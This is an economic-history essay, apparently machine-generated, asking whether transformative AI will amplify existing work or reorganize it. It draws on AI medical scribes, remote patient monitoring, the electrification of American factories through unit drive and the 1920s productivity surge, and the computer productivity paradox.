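# Will transformative AI amplify current life or reorganize society? The evidence from electricity, computers and early AI use

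## Amplifying current life or reorganizing it

A new technology can give people more of what they already have, or it can lead them to rearrange their work, firms, homes and institutions. Historians and economists have studied both effects for electricity and computers. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to assume one or the other, often without saying so. Two forecasters can agree on how good the technology will get, yet one may expect the same doctors to see the same patients a little faster while the other expects most patients to stop coming in.

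Medicine already has examples of both. When doctors use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, patients still book, travel, wait and sit down with the doctor, but the doctor may spend less time on documentation. In an emergency department, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* linked the scribe to 28 percent less documentation time, a reduction of 72.6 seconds per patient, or about 24 minutes over an eight-hour shift with 20 patients. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found a saving of 13.6 minutes a day in one medical group, although most of its doctors believed they were saving hours a week.

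*Post-discharge digital self-management for acute coronary syndrome patients* describes a program that followed patients at home after they were hospitalized for a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Nurses at a monitoring center watched each patient's dashboard, answered questions by chat and passed unexpected laboratory values to a nurse practitioner. A cardiologist stepped in when symptoms needed interpreting. This replaced the first outpatient visit for all but 8 patients, or 5 percent. The program did not depend on AI, but AI can do some of the monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Orthodontic Care for Remote and Underserved Populations*, a review of research, describes software that reads pictures patients take of their own teeth, which lets them come in less often with comparable results. *The future digital outpatient clinic for movement disorders* proposes care in which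 most clinical data come from sensors in the home, but nobody yet runs such a clinic at full scale.

### A difference in kind

Amplification makes existing activities faster, cheaper or more plentiful without changing how they are arranged. Forecasters can predict it by extrapolating from the present, for example by assuming that a clinic will be organized as it is today but will work faster or treat more patients. In reorganization, people rearrange tasks, jobs, firms, places or rules around what a technology makes possible. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) makes much the same distinction within companies, between efficiency gains and a "systematic reconfiguration of work, processes, and governance".

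Evidence from clinics suggests that reorganization differs from amplification in kind rather than degree. In a simulation of primary care, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that note-writing fell from 36.3 percent of the encounter to 11.2 percent, a 69 percent drop in documentation time, but the length of the visit did not change significantly. The effect on the task was very large, yet the arrangement around it stayed the same. The heart program removed only one early appointment per patient, but it moved the follow-up into the patient's home and gave most of it to different staff.

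Cash machines are a clearer case, because bank tellers' work changed while their number fell only slightly. Bessen (2015), writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, reported that the average urban bank branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose 43 percent. Together, these changes imply that the total number of tellers at urban branches fell by only about 7 percent. Meanwhile, the job had shifted from handling cash to building relationships with customers and selling them financial products.

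Bessen's other example shows that the answer can depend on whose perspective one takes. In the nineteenth century, power looms took over 98 percent of the work that went into weaving each yard of cloth, but factories hired more weavers because cheaper cloth sold in far greater quantities. The looms amplified current life for shirt buyers, who got more cloth at a lower price, but changed the work of weavers, whose valuable skill was now coordinating several looms at once. A claim about either pattern therefore needs to specify what is supposed to stay the same or change, whether a task, a job, a firm or a whole sector.

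The same tool can also serve either pattern. Ercole (2026), in *The partial adoption trap*, built a mathematical model of doctors choosing what to do with a scribe. A doctor who uses it only to ease note-writing gets a private benefit $b_P$ at a cost $c_P$, whatever colleagues do. A doctor who also rearranges appointments to see more patients gets a smaller private benefit $b_G$ and pays a larger disruption cost $c_0$, since the booking system still runs on the old template and staff treat the new schedule as an exception. There is a collective benefit $B$ as well, of which each doctor who rearranges receives a share $\alpha$, but it arrives only once enough of the clinic has changed. Universal rearrangement can last only if

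$\alpha B > (c_0 - c_P) + (b_P - b_G)$

In words, the doctor's share of the collective gain has to exceed the extra disruption plus the private benefit given up. Even when it does, an old-style clinic with faster notes can remain a second stable outcome, and a clinic that starts with too few rearrangers drifts back to it. The model contains no data, so we can't use it to estimate how common this trap is, but it shows how amplification could persist in a place that would gain from reorganizing.

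### Size, speed and arrangement

People who argue about AI's impact often conflate how large the effect is, how fast it comes, and whether arrangements change. The teller and scribe examples show that size and arrangement are separate questions, and speed is a third. A scribe can spread quickly because one doctor can start using it without asking anybody else to change. Arrangements can also shift quickly, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the technology. *Implementing Digital Care Pathways and Changes in Contact Volume* found that by 2024 almost half of the specialist outpatient contacts it studied no longer took place in person, and named COVID-19 as one of the drivers.

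The distinction matters when interpreting forecasts. The view of AI as normal technology, for instance, is largely about speed. People who hold it expect AI to spread over decades, but they can still expect the economy to be thoroughly rearranged by the end of that period.

People can install a device that permits a new arrangement and still keep the old one. *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* pooled six randomized studies and found almost no difference in the share of patients who made outpatient visits (a risk ratio of 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.02). Across eight studies, monitored patients averaged 0.41 more visits than the usual-care group, which averaged about eight, but this difference could also be due to chance. The trials covered many diseases and health systems, so they do not contradict the heart program's results. A plausible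 explanation is that the heart program saved visits because its staff had redesigned follow-up around the monitoring, while many other clinics added monitoring to the follow-up they already had.

### Signs of each pattern

If the two patterns really differ in kind, they should leave different traces.

| Where to look | Amplification | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| Task times | Each step takes less time; the steps and their order stay | Whole steps disappear, pass to other people or run continuously |
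| Job definitions | Duties and training stay; each worker gets through more | Duties move between occupations, and new occupations appear |
| Firm structure | Same departments and reporting lines, with more output or fewer staff | Firms redraw departments, move decisions, or buy in what they used to do |
| New entrants | Established firms adopt the tool and keep their customers | Firms designed around the technology win customers from those with the old layout |
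| Institutional rules | Existing licensing, payment and liability rules still fit | Payers, regulators and courts rewrite rules that no longer fit |

Task times are the easiest of these to measure and probably the least informative. A researcher can time note-writing with and without a scribe, but not if the visit no longer takes place. The usual before-and-after comparison therefore works best where work is still organized the same way. Job losses are ambiguous too, because a department can shrink when everyone in it works faster or when its work has gone elsewhere.

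Rules change slowly and leave a public record, which makes them useful evidence. Sutton and Shiff (2025), in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, announced a voluntary ten-year test in Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for older people, starting in July 2026. Medicare traditionally pays for activities such as visits. Under the new model, organizations treating chronic conditions earn their full payment only when patients reach measurable goals, such as lower blood pressure, and they can deliver the care in person or remotely. Patients can enroll with them directly, which gives new entrants a way in. This rule suits the monitoring clinic much better than the note-writing one. However, it is still a test, and a payer may change its rules either because care has changed or in the hope of changing it.

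### What "transformative" means

Transformative AI is AI that can change most important parts of economic and social life in ways that are hard to reverse. Writers have used the term much more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) compared earlier definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. One required a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, another referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and a third included anything between a narrow task and superintelligence. Other writers talked of AI "transforming" business in the way electricity did.

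Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone separate three levels of transformative AI. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI, the middle level, would have effects as broad as those of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Radically transformative AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution, with sharp breaks in long-run measures of human progress and well-being. They doubt that electricity produced such breaks on its own. All three levels involve "practically irreversible change", which no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. For example, removing electricity now would very likely kill a great many people.

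Two people can agree that AI will be transformative and disagree about nearly everything else, because one may have electricity in mind and the other the industrial revolution. Economists have since added another meaning, based on what AI can do. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes a 2025 conference whose organizers asked participants to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds in almost every cognitive field, working 10 to 100 times faster. How society would use such systems is a separate question. Even an irreversible change may not reorganize society, because people can come to depend on a technology that merely gives them more of what they already have.

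### Terms from economics

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to make further inventions. The electric motor, used in looms, elevators and washing machines, is a standard example. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. The light bulb raised output per hour to a new level and then its contribution to growth faded, while the dynamo contributed to growth for much longer. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) call the evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology "suggestive". They count business reorganization among the further innovations that characterize such technologies, so classifying AI as one implies that some reorganization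 will follow.

Complementary investment is the spending on buildings, training, data, procedures and redesign that a technology needs before it pays off. A clinic that buys home sensors, for example, also has to staff a monitoring desk and teach nurses when to call a doctor.

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. In the emergency department, a doctor who sees 20 patients in an eight-hour shift sees 2.5 per hour, or one every 24 minutes. The scribe saves about 24 minutes a shift. Using that time to see one more patient raises labor productivity by 5 percent, but if the doctor spends it talking longer with the same 20 patients, measured productivity doesn't change.

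Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to measured labor and capital combined. Its growth is roughly output growth minus the growth of hours and of capital, each weighted by its share of costs. Suppose the department treats 5 percent more patients in the same hours but needs 5 percent more equipment and software, and capital makes up 30 percent of costs. The extra capital accounts for 30 percent of 5, or 1.5 percentage points, so TFP rises by 3.5 percent.

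Neither measure directly tracks how activity is organized. If statisticians count visits as output, the heart program appears to produce less, even though its patients got their follow-up care. Much complementary investment is also never recorded as capital, so measured productivity can fall while firms reorganize and rise later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

### Why electricity and computers

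Today's AI includes agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by acting through software. In late 2026, under human direction, they can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Working unaided, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

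AI tools have not been in use long enough to show how a society uses them over a generation. Electricity and computers, which are also general-purpose technologies, have a longer record, and both spread far enough for historians to follow what happened in firms that reorganized and in firms that did not. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) gives the main reason to distrust the comparison. If AI systems begin to improve themselves in a feedback loop, the gradual adjustment of markets and institutions that followed electricity and computing may be a poor guide. The comparison is therefore only a starting point, and we begin with electricity because it is better documented. A factory owner could use it to turn the old shafts and belts or could give every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

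## How electricity changed factories

In 1880 a typical American factory ran all its machines from one steam engine or water wheel. By 1930 electric motors did most of this work, and many machines had their own motor. Devine traced the change in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), using trade journals, the proceedings of engineers' meetings and census figures. Manufacturers went through four ways of getting power to a machine, and the first to use electricity hardly changed the factory.

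### From one engine to many motors

Under line shaft drive, the engine turned long iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power to shorter countershafts and from there down to the machines. The shafts and belts turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use. An operator started a machine by working a clutch or by pushing its belt from an idle pulley onto a driving one. If a shaft or the engine broke, a whole room stopped, and sometimes the whole factory.

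This system also fixed the layout, because machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts for the belts to reach them. Belts between floors ran through holes that could spread a fire, so owners of large plants often enclosed the belts in costly towers. A large plant could have thousands of feet of both shafting and belts, and workers filled the oilers every day and shortened the belts as they stretched. Engineers estimated that turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

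Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. In the early installations, known as electric line shaft drive, the owner replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept every shaft, belt and pulley. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The power came by overhead line from a dam upriver. On the factory floor this was amplification, because the looms stayed where they were and the weavers did the same work. It was also a sensible purchase, since the owner had to change only the power source of a system that everyone in the mill understood. One shoe factory in Maine kept its electric line shaft drive until 1962.

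Group drive began to give factories more freedom in how they arranged their machines. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to arrange their machines in groups and give each group a short shaft with its own motor. General Electric did this at its works in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting in perhaps 40 shops. Each shop still had belts and shafts, but no shaft connected one shop to another. A manager could stop one department while the others ran, or run one alone at night, and a broken shaft stopped one shop instead of the whole plant.

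The short shafts could also point in any direction, which gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building. Driving machines in those wings by belt from a central shaft would have been very troublesome. Near Niagara Falls, the country's largest nut and bolt factory used group drive to run specialized shops, so machines that did related work no longer had to stand far apart. Many owners paid less for fire insurance because they could close the holes in the floors and walls.

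Unit drive gave each machine its own motor, which eliminated the need for the shafts. Each machine needed only a wire to supply its power, so a manufacturer could put it anywhere a wire could reach and move it later without disturbing the others.

Machines could therefore be arranged in the order of the work, so that each piece went straight from one operation to the next. Under the old system, a part might cross the building several times because the shafts had determined where the lathes and drills went. Single-story buildings also became practical. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) explains that stacked floors had kept every machine close to the engine but needed a reinforced structure to hold up the machinery. Distance mattered much less once wires carried the power, so a factory could spread out on one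 level, under a lighter roof that no longer carried shafting.

Clearing the ceiling also made room for overhead cranes, which belts had kept out of most of the factory. At an engineers' meeting in 1895, one speaker said that lifting heavy pieces in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting them. With portable electric tools, workers could also take a drill to a large casting instead of hauling the casting to a drill. Machines could now be shut down individually. A failed motor stopped only one machine, and an idle machine used no power.

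Some gains came from removing the belts and shafts that had driven the machines. The U.S. Government Printing Office added 40 presses without enlarging its floor, because it could now use space that had been good only for storage. Factories could put lamps and skylights where the belts had been, and the shafts no longer threw greasy dust into the air. Operators could run machines at a steady speed, whereas belts had slipped under load and slowed them down. Fast-growing firms could add a department without rehanging shafts, and a historian of the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut concluded that this was the company's main reason for switching to electricity.

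### Savings on coal and gains in output

The coal that electricity saved did little to reduce factories' total costs. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but according to Devine fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of producing a unit of output, so the saving was about 0.1 to 0.75 percent of total cost. The entire cost of driving the machinery, including equipment and maintenance, was less than a tenth of production cost and probably nearer a twentieth.

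Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive, in which several machines shared one. Machines in a group rarely all needed full power at the same moment, so the shared motor could be fairly small. With unit drive, each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, and total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large. The owner saved on shafts, belts and heavy roofs, but usually not enough to make up the difference.

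Manufacturers bought electric drive anyway. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have chosen it even if it had needed several times the power of shafts and belts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from a number of factories. Output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. A 20 percent gain lowers the cost of labor and plant per unit by a sixth. That is far more than any saving on coal, so a forecast made in 1900 from power costs alone would have missed most of electricity's value.

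The engineers' testimony is strong evidence of how the gains came about. People who ran or equipped factories repeatedly described the same physical changes, and anyone could check that overhead belts blocked cranes. The testimony is much weaker evidence of how large the gains were. Manufacturers reported their own estimates at technical meetings, where satisfied users were probably more willing to speak than disappointed ones, and some of the witnesses worked for companies that sold motors. They also compared the same factory before and after, so a new layout, a better foreman or a rise in orders could account for part of the reported 20 to 30 percent gain. The reports date from 1901, when few American factories used electricity extensively.

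The gains did not come automatically either. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company, an electric utility, offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. It sent engineers to help customers raise their output.

### The delay

Electric motors took about 35 years to overtake steam as the main source of factory power, and the large rise in productivity came in the following decade.

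| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

In the economist John Kendrick's figures for American manufacturing, output per hour rose 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and 72 percent in the following decade. Output per unit of capital fell for 40 years, then rose by half.

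The electric share counts motors of every kind, including those that turned old shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which arrangement factories used, so Devine had to date unit drive indirectly. Engineers were still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926. Toolmakers were also slow to build machines around motors. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Power capacity relative to the stock of capital barely changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by more than a third in ten years. Giving each machine its own motor would have required an increase of about that size, although the growth of purchased power also contributed. This evidence suggests that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

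The best-known explanation of the delay comes from the economic historian Paul David, who set it out in a 1990 article and in a longer essay. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he wrote that people in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for measured productivity, and David wanted to show them that this had happened before. The two main obstacles in his explanation are the price of electricity and the old factories that still worked.

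Electricity from utilities became much cheaper, in real terms, only after about 1914 to 1917. Larger power stations and longer transmission lines lowered the cost of supplying it. Regulation of utilities also moved largely from town governments to the states, which made regional networks easier to build and finance. Factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57 percent of it from utilities. Buying power mattered most to small manufacturers who could not afford a generating plant and had often rented space in a large building where the rent included power from a turning shaft.

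The other obstacle was that a steam-powered factory was still worth running long after a better design existed. Its owner had already paid for it, so only its running cost counted in the decision to keep it. A replacement had to cover its construction as well. If $r_{old}$ and $r_{new}$ are the running costs per unit of output and $k$ is the cost per unit of building and equipping the new factory, replacement pays only when

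$r_{old} > r_{new} + k$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old shaft-driven factory makes an item for $1.00. A new electrified factory could make it for 85 cents plus a construction cost, $k$, of 25 cents, or $1.10 in all, so the owner of the old factory is right to keep it. Someone with no factory would do better to build the electrified one, because a new shaft-driven plant would add, say, 20 cents per item in construction costs, for a total of $1.20. Now suppose the local utility offers reliable power, so that a new factory no longer needs its own generators and $k$ falls to 13 cents. The electrified factory then costs 98 cents per item in all, and even the owner of the old one gains by replacing it.

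This reasoning fits what the utilities found, which was that power for driving machinery was easier to sell to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own electricity. The reasoning also explains why many owners used electricity in a limited way. They added motors to buildings still full of older equipment, which restricted where anything could go. During the investment boom of the 1920s, firms built many new factories, and these could be electric throughout.

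### The surge of the 1920s

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) examines what happened when the delay ended. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Kendrick's figures, which Devine also used, show that factories produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5 percent fewer hours of work.

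The acceleration was also widespread, occurring in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. The exception, transportation equipment, had done unusually well in the decade before. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished growth like yeast, which raises everything together, from growth like mushrooms, which pop up here and there for unrelated reasons. David and Wright borrowed this comparison, and the 1920s fit the yeast pattern. That counts against explanations based on a few inventions in a few industries and favors a cause that reached nearly all industries, as electric power did.

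Unit drive should have raised both output per worker and output per unit of capital, because it saved on shafts and heavy buildings and kept machines busier. If factories had merely bought more machines, output per worker would have risen while output per unit of capital stagnated or fell. In the 1920s, output per unit of capital rose in 15 of 17 industry groups, after falling in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Industries that electrified more of their power also tended to get more output from their capital, and this relationship grew stronger over the decade.

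David and Wright's explanation combined electricity with a change in the labor market, which people who retell the story often leave out. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war stopped most of this immigration, and new laws then kept it from recovering. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to the general price level, was 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, workers changed jobs less often, and firms had more reason to increase what each worker produced in an hour.

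The two changes probably reinforced each other. In a factory where materials flowed from machine to machine, one careless or absent worker could hold up many others, so steady employees were more valuable. Employers in the more advanced industries began to look for high school graduates because they wanted people who could follow written instructions and learn one routine after another, even though the jobs required no particular knowledge from school. Motors under local control also gave individual workers more room to specialize and use their judgment. A firm building a new plant could redesign its jobs at the same time.

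This makes it hard to say how much of the surge was due to electricity. In national and industry figures, productivity rose nearly everywhere when electrification peaked, but wages, hiring and investment changed in the same few years and also affected nearly every industry. The answer also depends on what counts as electrification. David and Wright treated Ford's assembly line, the mechanical handling of materials and continuous chemical processing as part of the electric revolution, though they acknowledged that mechanical handling did not require electrification. Counting these as separate inventions would give electricity a smaller share of the same gains.

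### The 1930s

Productivity growth in the economy as a whole sped up after most factories had electric motors, according to *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003). In the private economy outside farming, total factor productivity grew by 2.02 percent a year from 1919 to 1929 and by 2.31 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, despite the Great Depression. If electrification caused the surge, one might have expected growth to fade by then.

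The result depends on where the period ends. Kendrick compared 1929 with 1937 and found slower productivity growth in the 1930s than in the 1920s. But unemployment was 14.3 percent in 1937, against 3.2 percent in 1929, and productivity tends to look poor when an economy is running well below capacity. Field preferred to end the period in 1941, when unemployment had fallen to 9.9 percent. Rearmament had begun by then, but military spending was only about 5 percent of national output, so lessons from war production had probably not yet spread through private industry. The choice seems reasonable, although 1941 was not a year of full employment either.

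Much of the progress took place outside the factory. Productivity growth rose from 2.51 to 5.55 percent a year in electric utilities and from 1.63 to 2.91 percent on the railroads. The railroads' capital stock was shrinking after 1931, and a writer in 1940 attributed their gains in the 1920s largely to new investment and those of the 1930s to better organization. Governments were also building the roads that trucks and cars needed. Manufacturers nearly tripled their research staff between 1933 and 1940.

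There was still a break in manufacturing productivity after 1919. Productivity in manufacturing grew much more slowly from 1929 to 1937 than in the 1920s, even if the Depression exaggerates the difference. But Field's work does undermine the attribution of growth across the whole economy between the wars to factory motors. Some advances of the 1930s also built on opportunities left unused in the 1920s, so it is difficult to attribute a decade's gains to that decade's inventions.

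### Electricity in other countries

Other countries used the same motors under different conditions, so comparing them with the United States can help separate the effects of electricity from those of American immigration law. Britain at first seems to fit the American pattern. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, and output per unit of capital increased in every industry group. The timing also fits, since Britain got a national authority to organize its electricity supply only in 1926, built most of its grid between 1929 and 1933, and had its fastest growth in manufacturing productivity after 1929.

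But Britain's gains were much smaller than those in the United States. Real wages jumped in both countries, so expensive labor alone can't explain the gap. David and Wright point to American managers' long experience with high wages and to the supply of high school graduates, which Britain lacked. Their explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the same technology can produce very different results depending on schools and management.

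In their 2002 paper, Ristuccia and Solomou compared the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan using a statistical method that separates the long-run trend in output per worker from booms and slumps. They estimated that the American trend began to accelerate in about 1906 and had reached its new, higher rate by about 1924. Part of the rapid growth of the 1920s therefore came from a business boom, on top of a change that had started earlier. If they are right, unit drive came too late to have started the acceleration, though it could have helped to complete it.

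The other three countries adopted electricity roughly 10 to 15 years later than the United States. British and German factories used about as much electricity per worker in 1925 as American factories had in 1912. In Britain and Japan, productivity accelerated after a similar delay, as the theory predicts. Germany was the exception. Its manufacturing productivity grew quickly between 1925 and 1938, but no faster than in its good periods before the First World War, and not fast enough to return to the old trend. The paper attributes this to the damage of war and hyperinflation and, later, to a tightly regulated economy. It concludes that electrification was possibly necessary for the acceleration but certainly not sufficient.

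Ristuccia and Solomou reached a less favorable result in a later paper, *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (2014), which used a new dataset that added France. They tested whether electric power brought the productivity bonus that many models of general-purpose technologies assume. They found no general boost across the five countries, and the gains varied widely between them. This finding is consistent with engineers' descriptions of what unit drive did inside an American plant, but it makes the American surge a poor basis for generalizing about what happens to a whole country once a technology has spread.

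### Cheap power and early gains

Comparing countries or decades always mixes the effects of electricity with those of everything else that differed between them. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) instead compares places and industries within the United States between 1890 and 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had cheap power long before most others. Cheap power should matter more to industries that need a lot of it, such as iron and steel.

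They therefore looked at the gap in growth between power-hungry and less power-hungry industries, and asked whether it was wider in counties within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant than in counties farther away. In simplified notation, their equation for each census year was

$\Delta \log y_{ic} = \gamma \, (HP_i \times Prox_c) + \theta_i + \theta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$

Here $\Delta \log y_{ic}$ is the growth since 1890 of, for example, output per worker in industry $i$ and county $c$. $HP_i$ is the amount of power the industry needed per unit of output in 1890, before electric motors were common, and $Prox_c$ indicates whether a hydroelectric plant was nearby. The two $\theta$ terms remove the effects of anything that influenced an industry everywhere, such as a nationwide invention, or a county as a whole, such as a good harbor. $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is the unexplained remainder. The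 coefficient $\gamma$ measures the extra growth of industries that needed more power in places with cheap electricity.

The effect appeared by 1900. By 1920, being near hydropower was associated with productivity growth about 10 percent faster in an industry at the 75th percentile of power needs than in one at the 25th. Factories also reorganized work early. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, industries near hydropower that needed a lot of power used more capital per worker, employed a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a larger share of low-skilled workers, and had a wider variety of occupations. Employment grew along with productivity only where firms were small.

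These results partly revise the usual account of the delay. Fiszbein and colleagues also found long lags when they compared industries nationally without regard to location. They found early gains only when they accounted for access to cheap power. Factories near a dam gained quickly even though the country as a whole was slow, which suggests that managers could learn to use electricity faster than David's account implies. The results still support his emphasis on the price and supply of power. They also fit the economics of replacing old factories, because an owner will scrap a working plant sooner if the new one is cheap enough to build and run.

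The comparison has weaknesses. Power companies might have built where heavy industry was about to grow anyway, although the paper found no clear sign that such industries already had an advantage in those counties in 1880. The gains by 1900 also came surprisingly early, when electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery nationwide. Because the method measures a gap between industries, it can't show how much electricity added to national productivity.

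It also leaves open how much of the gain came from the new layouts. The paper suggests cheaper energy may account for much of it. Fuel was such a small part of most manufacturers' costs that a lower power bill alone seems unlikely to explain a 10 percent difference, but these were the industries that used the most power. The census recorded their horsepower, output and workers, but not whether a factory had a motor on every machine or one motor turning the old shafts.

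## What company and national data show about computers

Economists have better records on computers than the census provides on electric factories, because they have surveyed companies about both their equipment and how they organize work. They turned to those surveys after finding a puzzle in national statistics.

### Solow's remark

In *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), the economist Robert Solow reviewed a book about American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. They believed that programmable machinery had brought a revolution that American industry had failed to exploit. They saw no need to show a break in productivity growth, because that would depend on how effectively firms used the machines. Solow called this a cop-out. Productivity growth had slowed during the supposed revolution, even in Japan. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics,"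 he wrote, and economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

His complaint was fair. If a technology pays off only when people use it well, slow growth can't be evidence against the technology unless someone measures how people use it.

American output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2 percent a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell from 2.2 percent a year to 0.3 percent. TFP growth then surged for about a decade, averaging 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, before falling to 0.40 percent a year from 2005 to 2017, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

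One explanation for the weak early figures is that firms did not yet have many computers. Triplett (1999) listed this first in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, a review of the common explanations. In a talk, Syverson (2022) put computers at about 5 percent of the equipment owned by American businesses in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit and double the share of ten years earlier. Computers could have been very profitable for their owners and still have moved the national figures only slightly.

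Statisticians also had trouble measuring what computers produced. By official figures, American banks in the late 1990s were only about 80 percent as productive as in 1977, and lawyers only 65 percent. In *Beyond Computation* (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt doubted this because bank customers had gained 139,000 24-hour cash machines over the same period. Statisticians had always missed some improvements in quality, so these errors could explain a productivity slowdown only if they had grown. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argued that they had, because computers mostly improved hard-to-measure things like convenience and variety. Supermarkets, for example, introduced 1,281 new products in 1964 and 16,790 in 1992.

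### Making computers and using them

Computers can raise national productivity when their makers build much better machines with the same workers, or when the companies that buy them produce more. Economists separate these effects with growth accounting, which attributes part of the growth in output to each input and the rest to total factor productivity (TFP).

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used this method to estimate how much computers added to output growth, as did Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh. Both pairs of economists put the contribution at about 0.3 percentage points a year in the 1970s and 1980s, and at 1.0 or 1.1 points in the second half of the 1990s. The later contribution is very large for one technology and accounts for much of the surge.

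A good part of the gain came from the computer industry itself. Americans spent about 1.4 percent of national income on computer hardware in 1997, and its quality-adjusted price was falling by about 25 percent a year. Even with spending at a constant share of income, the extra computing would add 1.4 × 0.25, or 0.35 percentage points a year, to real output growth. Other industries didn't have to reorganize for this gain to appear. Some researchers therefore worried that productivity was rising mainly in the computer industry and much less among computer users.

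How the credit for productivity gains is divided between computer makers and their customers depends heavily on the price index. Suppose an insurance company keeps its computer budget constant for two years while computer prices fall by half. The national accounts then record it as using twice as much computing, so its output has to rise to keep its measured productivity from falling. If statisticians had recorded a smaller fall in prices, computer makers would get less of the credit and the insurer more, but the total gain would be the same. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argued that even keeping measured productivity level was an achievement for a company whose equipment was changing so fast.

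Industry comparisons give more support to the view that using computers raised productivity. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen noted in *Americans do IT better* (2012) that American productivity growth accelerated after 1995, particularly in sectors that used information technology intensively, while European productivity growth did not.

Growth accounting has a more basic limitation in distinguishing amplification from reorganization. It assumes that every input earns a normal return, so in these calculations computers can contribute more only if firms buy more of them. If a company doubled the value of its computers by redesigning its work, the gain would appear as higher total factor productivity (TFP), and only company data could connect it to the computers.

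### Computers and work practices

Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe how MacroMed, their name for a large maker of medical products, bought computer-controlled equipment to offer more variety. Managers also stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines. The results were disappointing, because the workers kept following habits they had learned on the old equipment. One of them explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping a machine to change products. This had been good advice for the old machines, but on the new ones it led to piles of half-finished goods and wasted the flexibility the company had paid for.

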